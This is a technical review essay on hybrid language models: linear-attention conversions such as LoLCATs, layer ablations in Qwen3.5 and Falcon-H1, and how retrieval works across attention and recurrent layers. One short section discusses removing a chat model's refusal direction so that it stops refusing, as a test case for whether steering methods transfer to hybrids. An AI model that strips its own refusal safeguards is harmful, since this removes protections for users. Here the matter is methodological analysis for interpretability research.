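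Short benchmarks hide the problem. The linear part reads only tokens outside the window, so it has no input on questions shorter than 64 tokens. On WinoGrande, an extreme case, an otherwise unchanged Mistral scored 69.93 when the researchers cut it down to the 64-token window. This is exactly the original's score, so no defect in the linear part could show up there. The short questions also make the linear-only scores in the table hard to interpret. If the linear part could still read only older tokens once the window was off, it had almost no input on many questions.

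In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (August 2026) used no linear part at all. They limited the attention of ordinary transformers to 64 tokens, without further training. Four of these were always the first tokens of the text, known as attention sinks because transformers learn to put surplus attention there. With this limit, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8 on the six benchmarks, compared with 70.3 after LoLCATs conversion and 72.5 for the original.

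Harder tests showed failures that the short ones had missed. On school mathematics problems that require a written solution, the LoLCATs model solved 0.6 percent and the original model 50.8 percent. In the hardest of three tests of finding one hidden item in 4,000 tokens of text, LoLCATs with a 512-token window succeeded 5.8 percent of the time, an untrained window of the same size 23 percent, and full attention 99.8 percent. A working linear part should have helped most on this task. The comparison doesn't isolate the linear part's effect, because fine-tuning changed the LoLCATs model's weights and the untrained window had the sink tokens, but it is still evidence against the linear part providing useful long-range memory.

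Linear layers can learn more than this from a conversion. The same paper includes QRWKV6, a family of converted models that replace attention with a recurrent layer and keep no attention window. The QRWKV6 version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.3 on the six benchmarks, compared with 77.2 for the original, but it solved 44 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 75 percent. It had about 15 times as much conversion training as LoLCATs, so the lack of a window may not be the only reason its linear layers learned more.

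### Three ways to make the linear part contribute

Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three remedies, all of which give the linear part a period of training without the window:

- **Adding the window afterwards.** The linear part learns alone, by matching the original attention weights. The researchers switch on the window only when they use the model, so the two never train together.
- **HedgeCATs.** The linear part again learns alone, and a short round of LoRA fine-tuning with both parts follows.
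- **Scheduled sliding-window dropout.** During fine-tuning, the training program randomly switches off the window. In the most successful schedule it did so 90 percent of the time in the first pass through the data, 75 percent in the second and 50 percent after that, with a window of 32 tokens. When the window is off, the model can reduce its error only by improving the linear route.

The table shows the average score with both parts on. The "linear adds" columns show how far that score falls when the linear part is switched off.

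| Conversion | Mistral, both parts | Linear adds | Llama 3, both parts | Linear adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.48 | −0.08 | 67.55 | 1.47 |
| Window added afterwards | 66.02 | 4.36 | 67.91 | 6.08 |
| HedgeCATs, 1 pass | 65.85 | 0.76 | 68.99 | 2.97 |
| HedgeCATs, 5 passes | 65.34 | 0.44 | 68.09 | 1.72 |
| Window dropout, 1 pass | 66.15 | 3.76 | 68.12 | 5.47 |
| Window dropout, 5 passes | 66.30 | 2.26 | 68.58 | 3.93 |

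The Mistral versions all score within one point of each other, yet the linear part's contribution ranges from nothing to more than four points. Joint training also keeps shifting the models back towards relying on the window, and the linear part's contribution shrinks between the first and fifth pass under both HedgeCATs and dropout. Dropout slows this and gives the best Mistral score. HedgeCATs gives the best Llama score, but its Mistral version still depends almost entirely on the window. The schedule also affects the score, as dropping the window half the time while widening it from 4 to 64 tokens reduced Mistral's score to 61.4 after five passes.

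The paper concludes that LoLCATs models consistently do worse than models made with the three remedies, but the released LoLCATs Llama 3.1 model does better, scoring 71.08 against 68.71 for the same transformer with the window added afterwards.

It is also unclear what the revived linear part contributes. When the window comes afterwards, most of the linear part's gain in Mistral comes from HellaSwag, where the score is 51.2 with the window alone and 70.6 with both. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that in a closely related Mistral model, an untrained window that keeps the first four tokens (the sink tokens) loses less than one point on HellaSwag. The linear part may therefore be compensating for missing sink tokens more than retaining content. A window-only control that includes the sink tokens would distinguish these two effects.

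### What a test on a bypassed hybrid tests

Suppose a researcher removes the refusal direction from a chat model converted with LoLCATs, and the model stops refusing. If the prompt and reply together fit into 64 tokens, the linear part had no tokens to process. The success is then evidence only about sliding-window attention and the feed-forward layers, even though the model counts as a hybrid.

On longer prompts the linear part does receive input, and a benchmark ablation can't prove that the steering bypasses it. The researcher can easily check this by repeating the steering with the linear part off, since a bypassed hybrid works about as well without it. If the effect is the same size, the original test only measured steering through attention, so its success doesn't show whether the method transfers to linear attention, and neither would a failure.

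### Window length in hybrids trained from scratch

In a hybrid trained from scratch, the recurrent layers learn alongside attention, and the length of the attention window affects how much information they come to carry. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) built 1.4-billion-parameter models that alternate sliding-window attention layers with xLSTM layers, a gated recurrent design. They varied only the window length, from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and tested how well the models found items hidden in long texts.

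The model with the shortest window, 128 tokens, was best at retrieval. Averaged over tasks and text lengths, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the model with a 2,048-token window, nearly double that model's score. On the simplest version of the task, with texts of 131,000 tokens, models with short windows found about 30 percent of the items and the 2,048-token model found almost none. The researchers' explanation resembles the one for LoLCATs. Most of what helps predict the next word lies within the last 2,048 tokens, so a model with a long window can rely on precise attention, and training puts little pressure on its recurrent layers to learn long-range recall.

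A control model with 2,048-token windows and no recurrent layers had retrieval scores very similar to those of the hybrid with the same window. The recurrent layers of a hybrid trained from scratch therefore added almost nothing on this task. With 128-token windows, however, the hybrid and the attention-only model behaved very differently, and the hybrid was much better at predicting code, with a perplexity of 2.55 against 3.04 (lower is better).

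Very short windows lower scores on short benchmarks, where the 128-token hybrid averaged 39.8 and the 2,048-token one 40.9. Cabannes and colleagues therefore switched the window randomly between 128 and 2,048 tokens across training batches, then used only 2,048 for the last tenth of training. Like window dropout in conversions, this sometimes withholds attention so that the recurrent layers have to learn. At seven billion parameters, the resulting model averaged 37.9 on retrieval, compared with 34.8 for a fixed short window and 29.5 for a fixed long one. It also had the best short-benchmark score of the three.

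Replacing xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Qwen3.5, gave a similar retrieval result: 40.6 with the short window, 40.9 with random windows and 28.8 with the long one. But on two broader sets of long-text tasks, the Gated DeltaNet model with the long window did best. The benefit of short windows is therefore clearest for finding hidden items.

The effect may also weaken with more training. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, studied small hybrids that include full-attention layers, which can attend to the whole text. Sliding windows of 2,048 tokens made the full-attention layers learn long-range retrieval later, but the gap between designs mostly closed as training went from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The 1.4-billion-parameter models of Cabannes and colleagues were trained on about 107 tokens per parameter,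 near the bottom of that range. Longer training might narrow their gap too, although in those models the recurrent layers would have to learn the long-range retrieval.

These experiments show that recurrent layers can go largely unused for one task even without a conversion, but not that hybrids trained from scratch bypass their non-attention part in general, as the LoLCATs models do. A LoLCATs model combines inherited attention, trained on trillions of tokens, with feature maps trained on only 40 million. It also puts both parts in the same layer, where the attention window can stand in for the linear part. In Qwen3.5 or Jamba, a non-attention layer is the only token mixer at its depth and has trained together with the rest of the model. Borobia and colleagues found that removing the non-attention part of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 severely damaged the models, which would not be expected if that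 part were bypassed.

Even among conversions, the risk depends on the method. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes a common recipe for hybrids that alternate whole layers, in which each new linear layer first learns to match the output of the attention layer it replaces. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) starts by training a version with linear attention in every layer. In both approaches, the linear layer must learn its first training target without windowed attention alongside it. Later fine-tuning could still shift work to the remaining attention layers, so these hybrids need their own switch-off tests.

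## What is lost when each kind of layer is switched off?

Hybrids trained from scratch rely on both kinds of layer. The most detailed evidence comes from *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), the March version of the ablation paper retitled in June. From ablations of two small hybrids, the paper also concludes that the non-attention layers are the "backbone" of language modelling and that attention only refines their output. The evidence for the backbone claim is reasonable in one model and poor in the other.

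### Skipping a layer and zeroing a path

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use Gated DeltaNet and six use full attention. To switch off a layer, the researchers skipped it, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l \quad \text{instead of} \quad h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ is everything the layer adds, including the output of its feed-forward part.

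Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks. Each runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side on the same input and adds both results to the stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f^{\text{att}}_l(h_l) + f^{\text{ssm}}_l(h_l)$$

In this model the researchers set one of the two terms to zero. The other path and the feed-forward part kept running.

They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on five benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss in predicting the next token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The benchmark scores in the table are percentages.

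| Model | Switched off | Perplexity | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Nothing | 7.6 | 48.9 | 35.0 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Linear attention | 268,337 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | Attention | 625 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
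| Falcon-H1 | Nothing | 5.6 | 56.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| Falcon-H1 | State-space path | 295 | 22.4 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| Falcon-H1 | Attention | 17.7 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 22.7 |

Random guessing scores about 25 percent on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so both models are at chance on MMLU and ARC-Challenge when either kind of layer is switched off. Without attention, they keep some ability only on HellaSwag. TruthfulQA is not very informative here, because even the intact models score poorly on it.

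These results differ sharply from the bypassed conversions, which scored almost as well without their linear part. The MMLU results fit the account in which the two kinds of layer work only together. They could do so through the division of labour proposed in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), where linear attention builds the query and ordinary attention does the lookup. But a model too damaged to answer questions would give the same scores.

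### Layer count and feed-forward parts in Qwen

In Qwen, perplexity rises 35,200-fold without linear attention and 82-fold without attention, but the first ablation removes 18 layers and the second only six. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss gives a fairer comparison. It rises from 2.03 to 12.50 without linear attention, or by 0.58 per removed layer, and to 6.44 without attention, or by 0.74 per removed layer. By this measure, the linear layers no longer appear more important. These averages do not prove that an attention layer matters more, however, because damage does not simply add up across layers.

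The larger perplexity is also hard to interpret on its own. A model that assigned the same probability to every token would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 151,936 for the earlier Qwen-3 models. The ablated model's perplexity of 268,337 is higher than that, so its predictions are no longer useful, and any further increase mostly reflects how much probability it assigns to wrong tokens.

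Skipping whole layers also removes 18 feed-forward parts in one case and six in the other. In ordinary transformers, removing these parts often does more damage than removing attention. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier pruning experiment on Mistral-7B, a 32-layer transformer. Removing the eight least important attention parts lowered its average score from 70.3 to 69.7 percent, while removing eight feed-forward parts lowered it to 53.4 percent. A Qwen model that has lost three-quarters of its feed-forward parts might therefore fail even if all its token mixers still worked. Zeroing only the mixers' outputs would have avoided this problem.

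To control for the number of layers removed, Borobia and colleagues also removed equally many layers at random, three times for each condition. The average benchmark score was 20.2 percent without the 18 linear layers and 19.9 percent without 18 random ones. It was 21.0 percent without the six attention layers and 20.6 percent without six random ones. These benchmarks therefore cannot show that either kind of layer has a special role, because removing even six random layers lowers the average to about 20 percent.

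The 18-layer control is also weak because Qwen has only six attention layers, so any set of 18 layers must include at least 12 linear ones. The random control therefore removes mostly the same layers as the targeted ablation.

### The first layer decides the random control

The perplexity comparison seemed better controlled. Perplexity averaged 41,154 across five trials that each removed six random layers, compared with 625 when the six attention layers were removed. The researchers concluded that attention is 66 times more redundant than a random set of six layers.

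One of the five random trials accounts for this entire difference. It removed layer 0, the model's first layer, and its perplexity was 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, lower than the 625 from removing attention. Removing attention is therefore more harmful than removing an average random set that leaves the first layer in place, which reverses the conclusion about redundancy.

A random set of six of the 24 layers has a 25 percent chance of including layer 0. Five such sets would all miss it about 24 percent of the time, and the researchers would then probably have reported the opposite, that attention was less redundant than other layers. Four trials are also too few to establish that firmly.

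The same problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of layer, because layer 0 in Qwen is a linear-attention layer. Switching off linear attention always removes it, and switching off attention never does. Removing six layers that included layer 0 raised perplexity to 204,370, not far below the 268,337 from removing all 18 linear-attention layers. Much of the damage that the paper attributes to linear attention could therefore come from losing the first layer, whatever its type. In tests that removed one layer at a time, losing layer 0 also caused the largest drop on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

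First layers are also critical in models without linear attention. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that dropping the first layer is catastrophic in the transformer families GPT-2 and Pythia, while the middle layers tolerate removal well. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from ten transformers and added up the resulting increases in loss. The first layer accounted for an average of 62 percent of the total, and for 89 percent in Qwen3-0.6B, a transformer close in size to the hybrid. In four Mamba models, the average was only 19 percent. A strong dependence on the first layer is therefore typical of transformers and doesn't show that linear attention has a special role.

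Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer with 24 layers. Removing six raised its perplexity 640,763-fold, compared with 5,401-fold in the hybrid, and they inferred that hybrids have a built-in resilience that transformers lack. These figures are averages over five random draws and are too unstable to support that inference. Without the trial that removed layer 0, the hybrid's average increase would be about 46-fold. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports similar instability in Mistral, where three random removals gave perplexities ranging from 8.7 to 134.7.

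A companion paper, *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), gives further reason for doubt. When the researchers skipped a uniformly selected third of the same transformer's layers, its most likely next token still matched the full model's about half the time. Which layers are skipped evidently matters a great deal, and a transformer can lose many without collapsing.

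The companion paper also contains better evidence that Qwen's attention layers matter as a group. It tests whether a reduced version of a model can draft text for the full model to check. When a third of Qwen3.5's layers were skipped, the full model accepted 23.3 percent of the four-token drafts in their entirety. When only the six attention layers were skipped, it accepted 1.9 percent. Skipping fewer layers did more damage, so the number of layers skipped cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the break in the alternating pattern on which the model trained, which leaves the remaining linear layers without the kind of input they were trained on.

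### Falcon permits a cleaner comparison

Falcon's parallel design avoids most of these problems. Switching off either path changes all 36 blocks, including the first, and leaves every feed-forward part in place. The two ablations therefore affect the same number of layers at the same depths. Perplexity rises from 5.6 to 295 without the state-space path and to 17.7 without attention. This supports the claim that the state-space path contributes more to predicting the next token in this model.

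Falcon's result also holds at a larger size. In the companion paper, Falcon without attention predicted the same most likely token as the full model 65.8 percent of the time, and a three-billion-parameter version did so 67.1 percent of the time. For Qwen3.5 without attention, the figure was only 20.3 percent.

The comparison does not match the two paths for size, and it has no random control for Falcon's perplexity, such as switching off one randomly chosen path in each block. Zero may also be a poor replacement value because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Suppose the state-space path adds the same large vector to the stream for every text. That vector carries no information about the text, but setting the path's output to zero would remove it and disrupt every later block. Replacing the output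 with its average over many texts would keep the constant part and remove only what varies, which would show how much of the rise to 295 reflects lost information. Other possible replacements are the output from a different text and the constant that harms the model least.

Borobia and colleagues also switched off each path in one third of the blocks at a time. This gives three direct comparisons, each at the same depth and with the same number of blocks:

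| Blocks affected | Path switched off | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 51.2 |
| Early third | State-space | 25.5 | 2.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Early third | Attention | 27.8 | 4.0 | 24.4 | 44.2 |
| Middle third | State-space | 45.4 | 28.0 | 59.2 | 45.7 |
| Middle third | Attention | 44.1 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 41.2 |
| Late third | State-space | 53.8 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
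| Late third | Attention | 55.3 | 26.0 | 65.9 | 49.2 |

On MMLU, a path's depth matters far more than its type. Removing either path in the early blocks drops accuracy to about chance, while removing either one in the late blocks lowers it by at most three points.

Switching off the state-space path in the early blocks reduces the HellaSwag score to near chance, but switching off attention there lowers it by only seven points. In the middle blocks, the model solves none of 50 mathematics problems without attention and 14 of them without the state-space path. These differences are the paper's best evidence that the two mechanisms have different functions, because neither depth nor the number of blocks can explain them. A single ranking of the components would be misleading, because the state-space path matters more for HellaSwag and attention in the middle blocks matters more for mathematics.

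The apparent effect of removing attention on mathematics depends heavily on how it is measured. Without any attention, Falcon solves none of the GSM8K problems. But when the attention-free version drafted text for the same kind of problem in the companion paper, the full model accepted 49.5 percent of its four-token drafts, more than for general knowledge or ordinary instructions. Much of a written solution is predictable wording and copied steps, and the full model corrects the draft every few tokens, whereas a model working alone has to get every important step right.

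### Which internal measures predicted the damage

Ablating the layers of a large model one at a time takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict from its activations which layers matter. Borobia and colleagues compared two activation-based measures with the drop in accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge when they removed single components.

The first measure is the relative size of a layer's change to the residual stream, $\lVert h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}\rVert / \lVert h_{\text{before}}\rVert$. In Qwen, layers that changed the stream more also tended to cause more damage when removed, but the correlation was weak, at 0.35, and accounts for about 12 percent of the variation. Much of the correlation may come from layer 0, which had by far the largest change (1.98, against an average of about 0.5 for the others) and the largest drop in accuracy when removed. A correlation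 of 0.35 across 24 independent layers would give a p-value of about 0.09, not the reported 0.006, so the calculation seems to count each layer more than once. In Falcon the correlation was weakly negative, at −0.27.

The second measure uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate residual stream to see which token the model would predict at that point. The measure is how much removing a component changes this prediction. The size of this change did not predict the loss of accuracy in either model. Falcon's state-space path had its largest effects near the end of the network, with a divergence of 32.0 at layer 30, whereas attention's divergence never exceeded 0.71. But switching off the state-space path throughout the last third of the network lowered the MMLU score by only three points.

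The two results are compatible, since a component can change the prediction at its own layer without changing which of four answers the model chooses. The late blocks do matter for longer outputs, as switching off their state-space paths reduced the GSM8K score from 40 to 16 percent. A strong logit lens signal is therefore a poor guide to where to probe or steer a hybrid, because it doesn't reliably show which layers a behaviour requires.

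### Removing a component and training without it

None of these ablations can show what the models would have learned without the missing component. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest treating the measured damage as an upper bound on a component's importance. Even that bound may not hold, because backup components can hide part of the damage.

The alternative is to train separate models, each without one component. *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model* (Koutsiaris, 2026) did this with a 12-layer hybrid that runs latent attention in parallel with a simple recurrent state-space layer. Latent attention compresses keys and values into a smaller vector before storing them. All versions trained for 4,000 steps on the same data.

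| Version | Active parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches | 217 million | 240 |
| State-space only | 203 million | 239 |
| Latent attention only | 177 million | 315 |
| Both branches, ordinary feed-forward parts | 171 million | 231 |
| Ordinary transformer | 117 million | 263 |

The first three versions use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through two of eight feed-forward networks. Among these three, training without the state-space branch did considerable harm, but training without attention did none. The state-space branch could evidently learn whatever attention contributed to this measure. But switching off attention in Falcon after training tripled the perplexity. Part of that increase may have occurred because Falcon's layers had come to depend on each other, rather than because attention does something other layers can't.

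This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments use different models. Koutsiaris also trained each version only once and did not match them for size or computing time, and the test text may overlap with the training text. The attention-only version did worse than an ordinary transformer with 60 million fewer active parameters, so its weakness may come from this particular form of latent attention. With perplexities above 200 on 512-token texts, none of the models had reached the stage where looking up distant details would help much.

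*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes a much larger set of models trained from scratch. For each type of linear attention, the researchers built a version without ordinary attention and hybrids with three to 24 linear layers per attention layer. They also trained a full transformer for comparison. The larger models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Borobia and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the linear layers that did best alone were not always the best in a hybrid, so testing a layer alone does not reliably show how well it works alongside attention.

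### From needed layers to the layers a method works through

The ablations show that the non-attention layers in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 contribute to what the models do, so a successful transfer to either model can't be dismissed as effectively a test on a transformer. They do not show that any alignment method works through those layers, because Borobia and colleagues used only base models and tested no probes or steering vectors.

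The layers a model needs most can differ from the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Abbes and colleagues compared the two in Zamba2-2.7B, which has 45 Mamba blocks and nine blocks with shared attention. They skipped each block and recorded the increase in loss, then trained the model on new tasks and measured how much each block's weights changed. The attention blocks make up 16.7 percent of the blocks but accounted for 10.4 percent of the increase in loss, so an ablation study alone would have suggested focusing on the Mamba blocks. However, the attention blocks received 31.6 percent of the weight change when the researchers trained all parameters, and 36.3 percent when they used LoRA.

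The relationship between the two measures also varies between architectures. In eight transformers of up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that did the most damage when skipped tended to change least in fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.39. In four Mamba models the correlation was +0.24, so layers that did more damage when skipped tended to change more. In Zamba2 it was close to zero, at +0.05.

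This difference affects fine-tuning. When Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on two tasks in succession, the models forgot more of the first task if only the layers that change most were trained than if only the layers that change least were. In the state-space models, the choice of layers made no clear difference. A rule for choosing layers can therefore work on transformers but not on another architecture, even though fine-tuning itself works on both.

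## Does attention alone do the retrieval in a hybrid?

Retrieval here means finding a particular item earlier in the text and repeating it, such as a name or the value that a list gives for a key. General benchmarks also test knowledge and reasoning, so a lower score after an ablation doesn't show which ability the model lost. Hybrids consistently fail tests of retrieval alone when they lack attention, but researchers disagree about whether attention does all of the retrieval. Michalak and Abreu concluded in 2025 that it does. In 2026, Zeng, Feng and Chen reported in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that linear-attention layers determine which item the attention layers look up.

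### What attention added to Jamba

In 2024, Jamba's developers compared an attention-only model, a Mamba-only model and a hybrid, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 250 billion tokens. The Mamba model nearly matched the attention model on most tests but did much worse on three, where the hybrid closed most or all of the gap.

| Model | IMDB (film reviews) | QuAC (questions in a conversation) | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) |
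|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba only | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

In the film-review test, the prompt contains several reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and the model has to label another. The Mamba model often replied "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead. It seems to have interpreted the reviews correctly but failed at in-context learning, which here meant picking up the answer format from the examples. The developers suspected that it lacked induction heads. An attention layer runs several lookups in parallel, each in its own "head", and an induction head finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copies what followed it. The developers found 12 heads in the hybrid that seemed to work this way, spread over all three attention layers.

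This comparison shows what attention adds to a Mamba model, but it can't show that attention does the retrieval alone in the hybrid. Another of the developers' results hints that it doesn't. Most transformers give their attention layers explicit information about each token's position. Jamba worked about as well without it, presumably because the Mamba layers before the attention layers already supply position information.

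Small models trained only to retrieve also suggest that attention and state-space layers help each other. Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (*Retrievit*, 2026) trained models of about 150 million parameters to find a pair of tokens in a sequence and output the three tokens that followed it. Hybrids needed about a tenth as much training data as pure state-space models. Those with one attention block after every one, two or three Mamba blocks also learned faster than a transformer of the same size, despite having fewer attention layers. If the Mamba layers contributed nothing to retrieval, replacing attention with them should not have helped. Transformers did better on a second task, naming a token's position in the sequence, so the benefit depends on what the model has to retrieve.

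### Switching off attention heads

Michalak and Abreu tested three already trained hybrids. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a collection of essays and asked each model for it. They used 100 prompts, with ten lengths of up to 4,096 tokens and ten positions for the sentence at each length. A complete match earned five points and partial matches earned fewer, so accuracy here is the share of available points.

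To switch off attention gradually, they measured how concentrated each head's attention was, using the entropy of its weights:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. A head that puts all its weight on one token has entropy 0, and a head that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has entropy 10. In each attention layer, Michalak and Abreu kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero. In the main experiment they did this only while the model wrote its answer, so all heads were active while it read the prompt.

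| Model | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Heads per layer at which retrieval starts to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 | 32 | 4 |

Jamba scored 100 percent with at least 27 heads per layer. Its score declined slowly as the number of heads fell to six per layer, then dropped steeply below that. The paper reports that all three models scored 0 percent with no attention. *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, Michalak's bachelor's thesis behind the paper, puts Jamba at about 3 percent, which could reflect partial credit for stray phrases.

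Pure state-space models often retrieve better when the prompt contains the text and the question twice, because they process the second copy of the text after seeing the question and can pick out what is relevant to it. Michalak and Abreu tried repeating the prompt in hybrids with zero, one and two attention heads per layer, and it did not restore retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the state-space layers in hybrids do not develop even the vague memory of earlier text that pure state-space models have.

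The results show only that these models can't retrieve the sentence without attention. Michalak and Abreu never switched off the state-space layers, so they could not test whether attention can retrieve it without them. In the two-switch table, "attention only" and "both together" predict the same failure when only attention is off.

Another experiment on RecurrentGemma-2B shows why the missing test matters. When the researchers switched attention off while the model read the prompt and back on while it answered, the model scored 68.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent intact. Only the recurrent layers moved information between tokens during reading, so the keys and values that attention later used came from a residual stream those layers had helped shape. But the result needs repeating, because switching off just a few heads during both reading and answering cut the same model's score to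 about 20 percent.

### Retrieval heads and the MMLU loss

Michalak and Abreu also ran Jamba on two general benchmarks. They switched attention heads off while Jamba processed the prompt, because these tests score the answer options directly after it. The score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by six points with five heads left per layer and by about 42 points, almost to chance, with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks such as judging sentiment, the score fell by 9.1 points with five heads and 6.6 with none. The large loss on MMLU without attention suggests that attention does more than retrieval.

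However, MMLU is partly a retrieval test. The prompt labels four answers A to D, and the model must look back a few lines to find the letter for the answer it chooses. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced this step to a few heads. In a cut-down Llama-3.1-8B, switching off one head reduced the MMLU score from 66 percent to chance. The model's average stayed at 39 percent on tests that score the full text of each answer instead of a letter.

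Bick and colleagues describe two roles that heads play in retrieval. A gather head condenses each segment of text, such as one answer option, into the segment's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer compares these summaries and copies the relevant information from the best match. Pure Mamba models also learn both roles, but their heads select less sharply, so the models need more of these heads and still perform worse. Recurrent layers can therefore learn to retrieve when a model has no attention layers.

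In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid, attention does the aggregating. Bick and colleagues selected nine attention heads especially important for MMLU and blocked only their lookup from the last token of the prompt. The score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while the average on the full-text tests remained at about 70 percent. Much of Jamba's loss may therefore also come from lost retrieval. The Jamba experiment can't show how much, because it removed all 128 heads, not just those that match answers to letters. Michalak acknowledges in the thesis that the MMLU result could mean attention has another crucial role, although the small loss on GLUE is evidence against this.

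A follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), shows that a hybrid needs few attention heads. The researchers ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much accuracy on a key-value lookup fell when each was removed. They kept the top ten and trained recurrent heads to replace the rest. The resulting hybrid scored 99.0 percent on the lookup task, compared with 13.2 percent for a version with no attention heads. Across five tests that rely on retrieval, its average was 95 percent of the original model's.

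The recurrent heads still contributed. When Bick and colleagues shrank the recurrent state from 64 dimensions to four in a version with 20 attention heads, accuracy on the lookup fell from 99.3 to 72.6 percent, even though the number of attention heads stayed the same. When they switched heads off one at a time, 11 of the 20 attention heads and five of the 492 recurrent heads were critical for the lookup. They describe the recurrent part's role as "auxiliary support" but do not explain what that support consists of.

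### One prompt through the Encode and Address blocks

Zeng and colleagues identified one such contribution in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. In each prompt, they list eight pairs, including cherry=steel and mango=wood, and then ask for the value of "mango". They also supply the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". All keys and values are single tokens, so the researchers can compare prompts position by position.

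Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. They form eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, with one attention layer after each block. When the researchers cut the network off early, its choice among the eight values stayed at chance up to layer 18. Adding layer 19, an attention layer, brought the first clear rise. They call this layer the reader. The mango prompt then passes through the model in these steps:

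1. The first block, layers 0 to 2, re-encodes each token so that later layers can still tell "mango" from "cherry". This is the Encode block.
2. Layer 19 stores keys and values for the dictionary tokens in its cache.
3. In layers 16 to 18, the recurrent state picks up that the question is about "mango". At the last token of the prompt, these layers write this information to the residual stream. Zeng and colleagues call them the Address block.
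4. Layer 19 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the mango entry, which receives 83 percent of one reader head's attention, and the layer copies information about "wood" into the stream.
5. Later layers, including the attention layers 23 and 27, process the result, and the model outputs "wood".

The third and fourth steps can be written as

$$q = W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(r + g), \qquad \text{score}_j = q \cdot k_j$$

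In this simplified form, $g$ is the Address block's output at the last token, $r$ is the rest of the stream, $W_Q$ is the reader's query matrix and $k_j$ is the stored key at position $j$. The reader compares the query with the stored keys, but $g$ largely determines the query.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues transplanted $g$ between prompts that had the same dictionary but different questions. For example, when they replaced $g$ in a prompt about "mango" with $g$ from a prompt about "cherry" and changed nothing else, the model answered "steel". Across three prompt formats, the transplant redirected the answer in 97 to 99 percent of cases. Transplanting the output of any other block at the last token had no effect, and neither did transplanting the Address block's output at the dictionary tokens.

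A successful transplant shows that $g$ can control the lookup. To test whether the intact model relies on $g$, the researchers recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the Address block. They measured selectivity, the log of the attention on the right entry minus the average log for the other entries. Selectivity was 5.45 in the intact model, so if the logs are natural, the right entry got roughly 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. With the altered query, selectivity fell to 1.36, or about four times as much attention, and the reader picked the right entry in only about half of the prompts. With the altered keys, selectivity fell only to 4.80, and the reader always picked the right entry.

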